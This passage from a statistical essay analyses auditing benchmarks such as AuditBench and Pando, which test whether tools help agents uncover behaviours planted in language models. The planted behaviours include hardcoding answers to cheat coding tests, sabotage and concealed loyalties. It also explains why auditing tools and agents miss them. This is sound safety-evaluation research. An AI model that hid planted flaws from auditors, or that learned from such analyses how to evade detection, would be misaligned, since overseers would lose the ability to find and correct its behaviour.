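Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (models trained on documents and then with SFT) and 22.2% on the hardest (models trained on transcripts and then with KTO). Both groups contain the same 14 behaviours.

The ranking also changes. Scaffolded text completion found the flaw in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO, but its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on transcript-trained models. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour produces similar text when it continues raw text. In the easiest group, the tool led the default agent by 46 points, and that group accounts for just over half of its overall lead.

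That 46-point lead can be tested without assuming any variances. Given success rates of 86.6% and 40.2%, the comparison is noisiest if each tool either always or never finds a given flaw, and the two never miss the same flaw. Scaffolded text completion would then do better on about eight of the 14 flaws, worse on two and the same on four. Even in this unlikely case, its lead would be 2.3 standard errors, just above the t-test's threshold of 2.16 for 14 flaws, although a sign test on eight wins and two losses would not be significant. The tool's overall lead would be less than one standard error in the same worst case with 14 independent flaws, so the published averages alone can't establish that lead.

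In the hardest group, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. But the group has only 14 models. With the running example's variances, the standard error of a gap would be about 9 points, so a moderately useful tool could easily go unnoticed. The nine poor results are also not independent, because they all use the same runs of the default agent. If those runs were lucky, every tool would look worse.

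A benchmark built only from document-trained models would make scaffolded text completion look excellent, while one built only from the hardest group would show no good tool at all. AuditBench's overall ranking gives four training methods equal weight, and nobody knows which most resembles how a real flaw would arise. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found the same split with a newer tool that isolates the strongest change training made to a model's weights. On AuditBench, the tool greatly improved on earlier methods for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for transcript-trained ones.

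Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the target models, all trained with SFT. Those 12 are nearly half of the SFT models, so some of the tools' advantage on SFT models may come from this adjustment, which also complicates the comparison with KTO.

### How much depends on the flaw

Petri transcripts beat chat alone by more than 35 points on models that defer to users, but lost to it by more than 35 points on models with the animal-welfare behaviour. Random variation between runs would typically change such a gap by less than 10 points, so it can't explain the reversal. The reversal probably occurs because Petri's long conversations can expose habits that a single question misses, while its standard scenarios mostly give the target model a chance to commit serious sabotage.

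The running example assumes swings of roughly this size. With its variances, the gap between two tools on one behaviour would typically differ from their average gap by 31 points. The match is only weak support for the assumption, because Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate a contrast.

A benchmark with a single flaw could easily have led to the wrong choice of tool. One target model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone mentions specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and with SFT, the default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and an agent with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8. If the tools were equally good on this model, a difference that large would arise less than 2% of the time. Yet sparse autoencoders gave little benefit over the whole benchmark. Even on this model, other tools did better. Activation oracles,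 which describe a model's internal activity in words, succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion succeeded in 15 each. This model was also one of the 12 used to tune the tools.

A different tool, scaffolded user sampling, worked best on the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. This tool has the model write the user's side of a conversation. The default agent rarely found the planted flaw, and no tool that reads internal activity helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this.

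In 2025, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving its single-model auditing game. Across AuditBench's 14 behaviours, the best tools didn't read internal activity. The two results are compatible because AuditBench used a different agent and had no training-data search, but they show that a tool's success on one flaw is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

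Some models may also show their planted flaw too weakly to count as full test cases. Every tool is likely to fail on such a model, so it adds almost nothing to a comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 of their Llama models show the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model does. They also released versions based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of these and found that only seven clearly showed the planted behaviour by criteria fixed in advance. Szablewski and colleagues tested their own models on 435 prompts that should bring out the behaviour and about 1,000 ordinary prompts that should not. At most 3.2% of replies to the ordinary prompts showed it.

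### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the quality of the evidence separately, without running an investigation. In one test, a language model made ten guesses from a tool's output alone. In another, a language model that knew the true behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's success rate.

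The agent never tried ordinary text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had the tool. The scaffolded version reliably reveals some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent found these in only about 15% of runs with the ordinary version. Both versions give the same kind of access to the target model, yet the scaffolded one raised the overall success rate by about 23 points. Much of the scaffolded version's lead therefore depends on how it presents that access to the agent.

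Evidence can also mislead agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as the default agent. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation, that the default agent almost never raised. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and agents then investigated the false confessions.

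Agents can misread accurate evidence. For a model that cheats on coding tests by hardcoding the answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

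AuditBench ranks tools as Claude Haiku 4.5 uses them, and a more capable investigator might use them differently. Adding flaws would not help, because the benchmark would still have only one investigator. Casper and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to replace their human judges with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. People did better and were more consistent, so the researchers recommended continuing to use human trials.

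### Pando: many flaws of one kind

*Pando* tests whether reading a model's internal activity helps when the model doesn't explain its decisions. Each model is a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, or fields. The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. In the car scenario, the fields include brand, price and mileage. A program generated a random decision rule for each model. The simplest rules depend on one field and the hardest on four.

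The models fall into three explanation settings: some learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and some learned no explanation. Each setting has 240 models, with 20 for each combination of three scenarios and four levels of difficulty.

Each tool gets the same ten examples of the target model's decisions. GPT-5.1 reads the examples and the tool's output, then writes a rule for predicting them. A second language model applies the rule to 90 new cases, and the score is the share on which it matches the target model. This score carries more information than AuditBench's yes-or-no result because a partly correct rule gets partial credit. The baseline is GPT-5.1 with only the ten examples.

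The best tool was relevance patching, which traces a decision back through the model to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. On models with no explanation, it scored 79.7% (90% confidence interval ±2.1 points) and the baseline scored 75.0% (±2.3 points), so the intervals narrowly avoid overlapping. The 4.7-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors if the two averages are treated as unrelated. But this ignores that both tools were tested on exactly 60 rules at each level of difficulty. Comparing them within each level removes the differences between levels from the noise, which makes the gap about 3.5 standard errors. Pairing the scores model by model would probably make it clearer still.

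*Pando* tested enough models to detect a lead that AuditBench would almost certainly have missed, but no single scenario would have shown it. Relevance patching led by 6.2 points on cars, 3.4 on films and 4.6 on policy violations. With about 80 models per scenario, none of these gaps reaches 1.96 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

Four models are far too few to rank methods reliably. The researchers had an AI agent try to improve the existing tools, and it first tested its ideas on four models at a time. It found that the same code could score 83.5% in one test and 77.3% in another, only because the language models' answers varied. That 6.2-point difference is larger than relevance patching's lead. Over 240 models, this noise would shrink to less than one point. The agent switched to 40 models and later repeated those tests several times.

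Prefilling, which asks the target model to complete a sentence such as "yes, because", ranked first on models with truthful explanations, at 81.8%. On models with false explanations, it scored 73.1% and ranked last among the tools that used GPT-5.1. As in AuditBench, the ranking depended on how the target models were trained, and adding more models of either type would only have made the two conflicting results more precise.

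### Rules that are too easy or too hard

The table compares relevance patching with the baseline by number of fields in the rule, on models with no explanation. Each row covers 60 models, and the standard errors are again calculated as if the two scores were unrelated.

| Fields in the rule | Relevance patching | Baseline | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
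| 2 | 90.4% | 83.9% | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 70.9% | 64.5% | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 60.8% | 57.2% | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The gap is smallest for the easiest and hardest rules. With one field, ten examples are usually enough to work out the rule, so a tool helps little. With four fields, hardly anything works. A simple program that copied the answer from the most similar example scored 59.0%, better than every tool except relevance patching.

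Scores on two-field rules vary a lot because some rules are easy to guess from the ten examples and others are not. With 60 models, even a 6.5-point gap on these rules is only about 1.8 standard errors. Scores on four-field rules vary less, so a 3.6-point gap there is slightly stronger statistical evidence of a difference.

A different measure separates the tools much better on the same models. The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.1's rule named the right fields, using an F1 score, which falls when the rule leaves out a relevant field or includes an irrelevant one. Relevance patching scored 78.4% and the baseline 61.6%, a gap of 16.8 points, or nearly 6 standard errors. For four-field rules the gap was 22.7 points, compared with 3.6 on the original measure. Relevance patching evidently helps GPT-5.1 find the relevant fields even when it can't work out the exact thresholds. A benchmark's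 makers may therefore be able to get a clearer ranking by scoring partial discoveries, without planting more flaws, though partial discoveries may not be what an auditor needs.

*Pando* also measured the tools' outputs directly, which helps to distinguish a bad tool from a good one that GPT-5.1 used badly. In the car scenario, relevance patching usually scored a field higher when the model's rule used it than when it didn't. For every field, a score picked at random from the first group was higher than one from the second at least 79% of the time. For the sparse autoencoder methods, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. Their outputs mostly reflected the input's topic, such as cars or prices, rather than what mattered for the decision. Unlike the agent that missed the cheating on coding tests, GPT-5.1 had almost no useful information to use.

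### Variety against number

Neither benchmark establishes which of its top two tools is better. Under the running example's assumptions, confirming a true 4.8-point lead for scaffolded text completion over scaffolded user sampling would take about 390 independent flaws with 16 runs each. In *Pando*, relevance patching led a simpler method, gradient attribution, by 1.8 points on models with no explanation, or about 1.5 standard errors when compared within each level of difficulty. Without pairing, confirming a true lead of that size would take nearly 900 models in that setting. Differences this small matter to tool developers, since the AI agent's best result after 78 attempts was only 1 to 2 points better than relevance patching.

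*Pando* checks the ranking of methods more directly by training extra models for the car scenario, giving them the information as fixed prose or as a list instead of in varied sentences. Across the three formats and three explanation settings, relevance patching beat the baseline in all nine combinations but beat gradient attribution in only five.

Additional *Pando* models would make these comparisons more precise, but only for short decision rules in a small model. They would not show whether relevance patching can uncover a secret loyalty to Russia. All 720 models might count as a single kind of behaviour in AuditBench's terms. AuditBench covers more kinds, but too few to reliably detect differences unless they are large.

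The two designs are most convincing where they agree, as they do on sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. These tools gave little or no benefit in AuditBench and scored within half a point of the baseline on *Pando*'s models with no explanation. A large general advantage for these versions of the tools now looks unlikely, though small gains remain possible because *Pando* would often miss a true gain of 2 points. AuditBench did not include relevance patching, so that method has not had a comparable second test.

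## What item response models say about difficulty

Some planted flaws barely help to compare tools. In *Pando*, the best tool's lead was smallest on the easiest and hardest rules. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that chat alone reliably exposed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, which left other tools little room to do better. Item response theory can estimate how much each flaw adds to a comparison. Researchers have also used it to make AI safety tests much shorter, in some cases cutting them to about ten questions. They relied on large question banks and results from more than a hundred models on the full tests, and no auditing benchmark has anything similar.

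### Tools as test-takers

Researchers in education and psychology use IRT to analyse exams. For an auditing benchmark, the tools take the place of the students and the planted flaws take the place of the questions. The one-parameter logistic model (1PL, also known as the Rasch model) assigns each tool an ability θ and each flaw a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The probability P that the tool finds the flaw in one run is

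P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where e is the constant 2.718. If the tool's ability equals the flaw's difficulty, P is 50%. An ability one unit above the difficulty raises P to 73%, and three units raise it to 95%.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each flaw:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With a = 1, a tool half a unit below the flaw's difficulty finds the flaw 38% of the time, and a tool half a unit above finds it 62% of the time. With a = 2, the two rates are 27% and 73%. With a = 0, all tools have the same chance of finding it.

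If every tool makes the same number of attempts at every flaw, the 1PL ranks the tools in the same order as their success rates. The 1PL becomes useful when tools have faced different flaws, for example because the benchmark's makers retired some and added others. The 2PL can change the order because it gives more weight to flaws with high discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates.

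Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, studied thousands of language models that had answered school questions on government and politics. Models derived from Mistral, a French family of models, formed a separate band, with different ability estimates from other models that had similar average scores. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination. The 2PL uses those same weights to calculate ability, so this result was inevitable and is not evidence that the weighted ranking is better.

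### Why very easy and very hard flaws add little

The information in an item measures how precisely one result on it locates a tool's ability. It depends on how much the chance of success changes with ability and on how noisy a single result is. In the 2PL, a small increase in ability raises the chance of success at a rate of aP(1 − P), which is the slope of the curve. A single result is 1 or 0, with a variance of P(1 − P). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

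I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

If a tool's results on different flaws are independent given its ability, the information from each flaw adds up, and the standard error of the tool's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

A flaw is most informative when the tool finds it half the time, as Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) also note in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Its information is then a²/4. At a success rate of 95% or 5%, the information is about a fifth of that. If every tool always finds a flaw, or none ever does, the flaw adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the ranking.

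Suppose two tools differ in ability by 0.5, and each makes one run on every flaw. The difference between their estimated abilities has a variance of 2/(nI) for n equally informative flaws. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gap must again be 2.8 standard errors, so

n = 2.8² × 2 / (0.5² × a²P(1 − P))

The table gives the approximate number of flaws needed, along with the gap between the tools' success rates.

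| Average chance of finding each flaw | Flaws needed, a = 1 | Gap in success rates, a = 1 | Flaws needed, a = 2 | Gap in success rates, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 251 | 12 points | 63 | 24 points |
| 75% or 25% | 335 | 9 points | 84 | 19 points |
| 90% or 10% | 697 | 5 points | 174 | 9 points |
| 95% or 5% | 1,320 | 2 points | 330 | 5 points |

Making all the flaws very easy or very hard multiplies the number of test cases needed by about five. Doubling the flaws' discrimination divides the number needed by four, but only because the tools then differ more on each flaw. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 24 points instead of 12, and larger gaps are easier to detect.

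The earlier power formula gives almost the same answer, requiring about 253 flaws to detect a gap of 12.4 points when the run-to-run variance is 0.25 and there is no tool-by-flaw interaction. IRT shows which flaws provide the most evidence, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed.

A flaw that the best tools nearly always find can still be useful. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish a test on which the top two or three models score about 95% from one on which most models score above 90%. Only the second no longer separates strong models from weak ones. An auditing benchmark meant to find the best tool also needs flaws that the best tools sometimes miss.

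### How ten guesses raise the floor

Because AuditBench accepts any of ten guesses, an agent with a useless tool could sometimes succeed by listing common suspicions such as flattery or self-promotion. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) allows for this with a floor c, below which the chance of success cannot fall:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A floor reduces the information because some successes are lucky guesses. If c were 20%, a flaw that the tool would otherwise find half the time would lose a third of its information, and one that it would otherwise find 10% of the time would lose about 70%. Generous scoring therefore removes the largest share of information from hard flaws, although it also makes more runs count as successes.

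Benchmark makers can measure the guessing floor directly. For tests like those in *Pando*, Wang and colleagues use two baselines without interpretability tools to account for rules that are obvious from the example decisions. AuditBench could do the equivalent by asking the agent for ten guesses before it has any contact with the target model. If the agent names the behaviour in 30% of these guesses, a tool that raises its success rate to 35% has probably contributed very little.

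### Short tests from large question banks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the largest study of safety tests with these methods, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 language models to the 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks, treating each model as a test-taker and each safe or truthful answer as correct. They dropped items that had no valid answers or on which all models got the same result, leaving 5,067. They then fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave each model one ability per benchmark.

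Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance in these abilities, while a single factor explained only 47%. One overall safety score can mislead because of refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

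To shorten the tests, the researchers repeatedly split the models at random, using three quarters to select items and the rest to check the results. They built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor. The table compares how well these tests and random sets of 25 items reproduced the models' full ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same.

| Factor | Selected items | Random items |
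|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The selection made a large difference only for truthfulness. For the other two factors, 25 random items did nearly as well.

Adaptive testing can shorten a test further. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that is most informative at that level. On three benchmarks, including HarmBench, rankings from about ten adaptive items had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. Full-score estimates from these items had errors 18% to 34% smaller than estimates from ten random items. With 50 items, however, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

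The program could choose ten informative items only after more than a hundred models had answered every item in the bank. The makers of an auditing benchmark would likewise have to plant hundreds of flaws and run many tools on all of them before they could choose ten for the next tool. Adaptive testing would not save the work of planting the flaws, but it would save runs. Making 16 attempts on each of ten target models takes 160 attempts, compared with 896 on all 56 in AuditBench.

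The 192 models also range in size from about one billion parameters to about a trillion, and they probably differ widely in behaviour too. Widely spaced models are easy to put in roughly the right order. A test of ten planted flaws with one run each, all ideally matched to the tools, would have 80% power only for a gap of about 55 percentage points, such as between success rates of 78% and 22%. A short test that reproduces a full benchmark's results also reproduces any error from the benchmark's choice of items.

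### When adaptive tests help

Hofmann and colleagues developed the adaptive testing method that several later studies use. They calibrated it on 102 language models and tried it on six others at various stages of training. With ten items per benchmark, its error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark was roughly half that of another method of choosing ten items. Scoring the answers with IRT improved the predictions, while adaptive selection mainly made the scores less noisy from one stage of training to the next.

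In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks, and the results varied much more. In each trial they held out ten models and calibrated on the rest. The table gives the number of adaptive items needed to reach a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full ranking, and the correlation reached with the same number of random items.

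| Benchmark | Items in full | Calibrating models | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 72 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 67 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 67 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 19 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 19 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection was very useful on AIR-Bench 2024 but no better than random selection on HarmBench. On SafetyBench it reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. Results were poor on both benchmarks that had only 19 calibrating models, and the same may happen on auditing benchmarks with a similar number of tools. But those two benchmarks are also the only multiple-choice tests in the set, so the number of models may not be the reason.

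IRT can also make high scores look further apart. On the Anthropic benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between 95.7% and 99.9% is real, since it means about 43 failures instead of one. With only 14 planted flaws and one run on each, a tool with a true success rate of 95.7% would find all of them more than half the time, and no IRT model could then distinguish it from a tool that almost never fails.

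One criticism concerns new models that are better than the ones used for calibration. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. When the new models resembled the old ones, two IRT methods missed the full score by an average of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The plain average of 50 random items missed by 4.8 points, and the average of 100 random items by 3.3. Using IRT therefore helped about as much as doubling the number of random items.

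When the researchers calibrated on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, this benefit disappeared. The IRT methods had errors of 4.7 and 5.1 points, compared with 4.6 for random sampling. Some other methods had average errors of more than 12 points. Only one method, which uses the new model's answers to correct the predictions, still beat random sampling, with an error of 4.0 points.

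Zhang and colleagues conclude that random sampling with twice the data beats every method, even for similar models. Their averages don't fully support this, because the best regression method missed by only 2.7 points with 50 items. Their result for stronger models matters more for auditing tools. People mainly want to test a new tool because it might beat the existing ones or find flaws in a way they don't, and calibration on existing tools is least reliable in those cases.

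### What 13 tools could support

In an IRT analysis, the number of test-takers limits how well researchers can estimate the properties of each item. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) cites a classic guideline of about 500 test-takers for a stable 2PL, and simulations in which 50 to 100 were acceptable if the test had at least 25 items and discriminations were modest. In AuditBench, the test-takers would be its 13 tool configurations. Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted a 2PL with 24 language models, which is already unusually few.

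Takayama and Shimizu note that asking the same model again can reduce noise but does not add an independent test-taker. In their simulations with 100 or more test-takers, the error in estimates of item difficulty and discrimination was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test-takers. If that rule held for smaller numbers too, the error would be about 3.6 times as large with 13 test-takers as with 169. The tools in AuditBench are also related, since three of them come in both a plain and a scaffolded version and the same investigator agent uses them all.

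Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Many had apparently reached the top 25 by luck. If an item happens to separate a small group of models perfectly, its estimated discrimination can grow without limit, because a steeper curve always fits the results better.

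The researchers reduced the problem with priors, which are assumptions built into the calculation that make extreme values less likely. The top items then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. The estimates for the apparently best items were therefore still considerably too high, even with roughly seven times as many test-takers as AuditBench has tools.

A rough calculation suggests that 13 tools are too few to estimate a flaw's discrimination precisely. Suppose a flaw has a true discrimination of 1, the tools find it about half the time on average, and their abilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is in line with AuditBench's published success rates. Even if the abilities were known exactly, 16 runs per tool would give the estimated discrimination a standard error of about 0.35. Adding the tool-by-flaw interaction assumed in the running example raises this to about 0.7. The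 estimate could plausibly fall anywhere from slightly below 0 to more than 2, so the benchmark could not distinguish this flaw from one with no discrimination or one with twice as much. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be about 0.6.

The difficulty of a flaw is much easier to estimate, at least for the tools already tested. Thirteen tools with 16 runs each make 208 attempts, so the run-to-run standard error of the flaw's average success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify flaws that nearly every tool finds or misses. A 1PL model would be reasonable for this, although it wouldn't change the ranking if all the tools faced the same flaws. Reweighting the flaws with a 2PL model would probably add more noise than it removed.

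Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the 1PL for all eight of their benchmarks because discrimination varied a lot between items. It probably varies a lot between planted flaws too. But there may be enough data to show that discriminations differ and not enough to estimate each one. Adding a floor for lucky successes requires even more data. With about 170 models, the floor improved the fit, according to one standard criterion, on only one of the eight benchmarks.

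Arkoudas and Batzoglou also use a simpler measure that may suit small benchmarks better. It is based on the average difference between pairs of models' scores on a task, so it doesn't require estimates of ability. Makers of auditing benchmarks could calculate it for each flaw, though luck would inflate the differences with only a few runs.

An item's difficulty and discrimination may also change when the item takes another form. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same questions. Under the 1PL, difficulty rankings agreed only moderately between languages, with average correlations of about 0.5. Discrimination was considerably less stable than difficulty. Planting the same flaw with another training method may also change these properties, so a difficulty estimated on document-trained models might not apply to transcript-trained ones.

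### Difficulty set by design

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this calibration by building items of known difficulty. *Pando* sets difficulty by the number of fields in the hidden rule, which is also the depth of the rule's decision tree. A rule of depth d has 2^d − 1 decision points, so a rule of depth one has 1 and a rule of depth four has 15. A program chooses new fields and cut-off values for each rule and keeps the answers roughly balanced between yes and no. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time, so a tool's failure is unlikely to mean that the model lacked the rule.

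The makers still need to find out how hard each level is for current tools, but a small pilot can do that because they would estimate only four average difficulties, instead of a difficulty and discrimination for each of hundreds of rules. They could then generate most of the new rules at levels where tools succeed about half the time. If tools improved, the makers could generate deeper rules without recalibrating the old ones, whereas an adaptive test can only choose from existing items.

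Rules of the same depth still differ in difficulty, as the two-field rules did, so each depth needs many rules. Answering yes every time would be right in about half of the cases, which sets a floor on the scale. Current tools would fail on most rules added at depth four.

Behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalties have no equivalent of depth. Benchmark designers could instead vary how rarely the behaviour appears, how specific its trigger is, or how thoroughly the model learns to conceal it. AuditBench's four training methods varied the average difficulty, but they also changed which tools worked, so a setting that makes flaws harder to find with one tool may hardly affect another.

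### One ability or several

The models described so far represent each tool by a single ability. In the 1PL, and in the 2PL with positive discriminations, the tool with the higher ability must have a better chance of success on every flaw. Results from AuditBench contradict this. Petri transcripts did better than chat alone on deference to users and worse on the animal-welfare behaviour, each time by about five standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

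The result also means that a flaw's difficulty depends on the method used to find it. The animal-welfare behaviour was very easy for the default agent, so runs with chat alone provided little information about the agent's ability. With Petri transcripts, the success rate was close to 50%, where a test case is most informative. Removing this flaw from the benchmark because the default agent nearly always finds it would also remove evidence of what Petri misses.

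A few clear reversals can show that one ability is not enough, but finding out how many abilities are needed takes far more test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete data for 134 models and could not settle the number, because some criteria favoured two abilities and others three. Hofmann and colleagues tried item response models with several abilities, but got better results by fitting a separate single-ability model to each benchmark.

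Takayama and Shimizu found that one component explained 64% of the variation between questions in high school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra. Their analysis used results from more than 6,500 model entries, and thirteen tools would be too few for a similar one.

Person-fit statistics offer another check. They measure how improbable one test-taker's pattern of successes and failures is, given their ability. Failing easy questions while passing hard ones, for example, is improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used these statistics to detect models told to be unusually cautious on some prompts but not others. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the check flagged at least 90% of these cases. It flagged only 35% when the models were cautious on every prompt, because a uniformly cautious model resembles a normal model with a different ability. An auditing tool that finds only one kind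 of flaw could produce a similarly odd pattern. However, the researchers set their threshold using 171 ordinary models, and auditing benchmarks have no comparable reference group.

Averaging over different abilities can hide useful information. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores from HarmBench, a benchmark similar to it, and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptive items reproduced the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three measured strictness in the same direction, raised the correlation to 0.96. Scores for auditing tools can't be reversed in this way, because finding a flaw always counts as a success. The tools' makers could instead report separate results for different kinds of flaw, such as those that emerge over a long conversation and those that a single question reveals. Any overall ranking would then depend on how many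 flaws of each kind the benchmark contains.

Information from different flaws adds up fully only if a method's ability is the only thing linking its results. Results on related flaws are linked in other ways too, so each additional related flaw adds less information, as with the design effect.

The LessWrong post *enough is enough measuring diminishing returns to benchmark* used results from about 70 models to estimate how correlated the questions in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, are after allowing for the models' ability. The average correlation was only about 0.0008, but even at that level, no number of similar questions could provide more information than about 1,260 independent ones. Estimates based on 200 questions had an error almost as large as the correlation, and with 50 questions the error was about 2.5 times as large. A benchmark with 56 planted flaws would therefore have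 little chance of measuring the correlation unless it was much stronger.

The assumption that each tool has a single ability matters most when a benchmark relies on repeated runs. If ability and difficulty alone determined the chance of success, a second run on the same flaw would be as useful as a run on a new flaw of equal difficulty. Detecting a 12-point gap could then take about 16 flaws with 16 runs each, instead of 251 flaws. With the tool-by-flaw interaction assumed in the running example, the same comparison would take about 59 flaws.

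## What variance decomposition says about adding flaws

Tools differ in which flaws they find, so a run on a new flaw usually reveals more about a tool than another run on an old one. Generalizability theory (G-theory) measures this by splitting the variation in scores by source. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963, and it is now standard in educational measurement. Applied to planted flaws, it shows that adding new flaws helps a great deal at first, but the benefit runs out if they all share a training method, an investigator agent or anything else that favours some tools over others.

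### Splitting the score table by source

In the invented table of five flaws and three tools, chat averaged 50%, prefill 60% and the activation reader 70%. G-theory treats each result in such a table as the sum of the overall success rate, the tool's general advantage, the flaw's general difficulty, how well the tool suits the flaw, and chance differences between runs. The variances of the last four terms are t² for tools, f² for flaws, s² for the tool-by-flaw interaction and e² for runs.

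Run noise is the easiest to estimate, because two runs of the same tool on the same flaw differ only by luck. The two runs disagree in four of the table's fifteen cells, which gives an e² of about 0.13. The cell averages also vary in ways that the tool and flaw averages don't explain, and subtracting the part of that variation due to luck leaves an s² of about 0.21.

The three tool averages have a variance of 0.010. If the tools were equally good, the interaction and luck alone would typically produce a larger variance, about 0.056 (0.21/5 + 0.13/10). Subtracting this expected noise from the observed variance gives a negative estimate of t², which analysts usually replace with zero. The 30 runs therefore provide no evidence that any tool is generally better than another, even though the averages differ by up to 20 points.

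### The reliability coefficient

Suppose every tool makes r runs on each of the same n flaws. A tool's average then contains its general advantage, the average difficulty of the n flaws, the average of n interactions and the average luck of nr runs. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are, so the variance between the tools' averages is

t² + s²/n + e²/(nr)

The flaws' difficulty doesn't affect the ranking because every tool is tested on the same flaws, as in the comparison of two tools. If one flaw in a benchmark of ten lowers every tool's chance of success by 30 percentage points, every average falls by 3 points and the order stays the same. If each tool were tested on its own random set of flaws, differences in difficulty would add f²/n to the variance of its average.

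The reliability coefficient is the share of this variance that comes from lasting differences between tools:

reliability = t² / (t² + s²/n + e²/(nr))

The coefficient is also the expected correlation between the tools' averages on two benchmarks that different teams built to the same design with different flaws. A coefficient of 0 means the ranking is all noise, and 1 means it would never change. Researchers often aim for at least 0.80.

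Flaw difficulty matters again when someone cares about the score itself rather than the ranking. A company might require a tool to find at least half of all flaws, and a mediocre tool could pass because the test set was unusually easy. Difficulty then adds f²/n to the noise, so a benchmark can rank tools reliably even when its scores are unreliable.

### Three ways to use 224 runs

A decision study applies this formula to designs that nobody has built. The one below takes s² = 0.045 and e² = 0.20 from the running example and assumes t² = 0.010, which gives the tools' true averages a standard deviation of 10 points. The averages that Sheshadri and colleagues published for AuditBench have roughly that spread, although some of it must be noise. Each design gives every tool 224 runs.

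| Flaws | Runs per flaw | Noise from the interaction, s²/n | Noise from runs, e²/(nr) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0009 | 0.71 |
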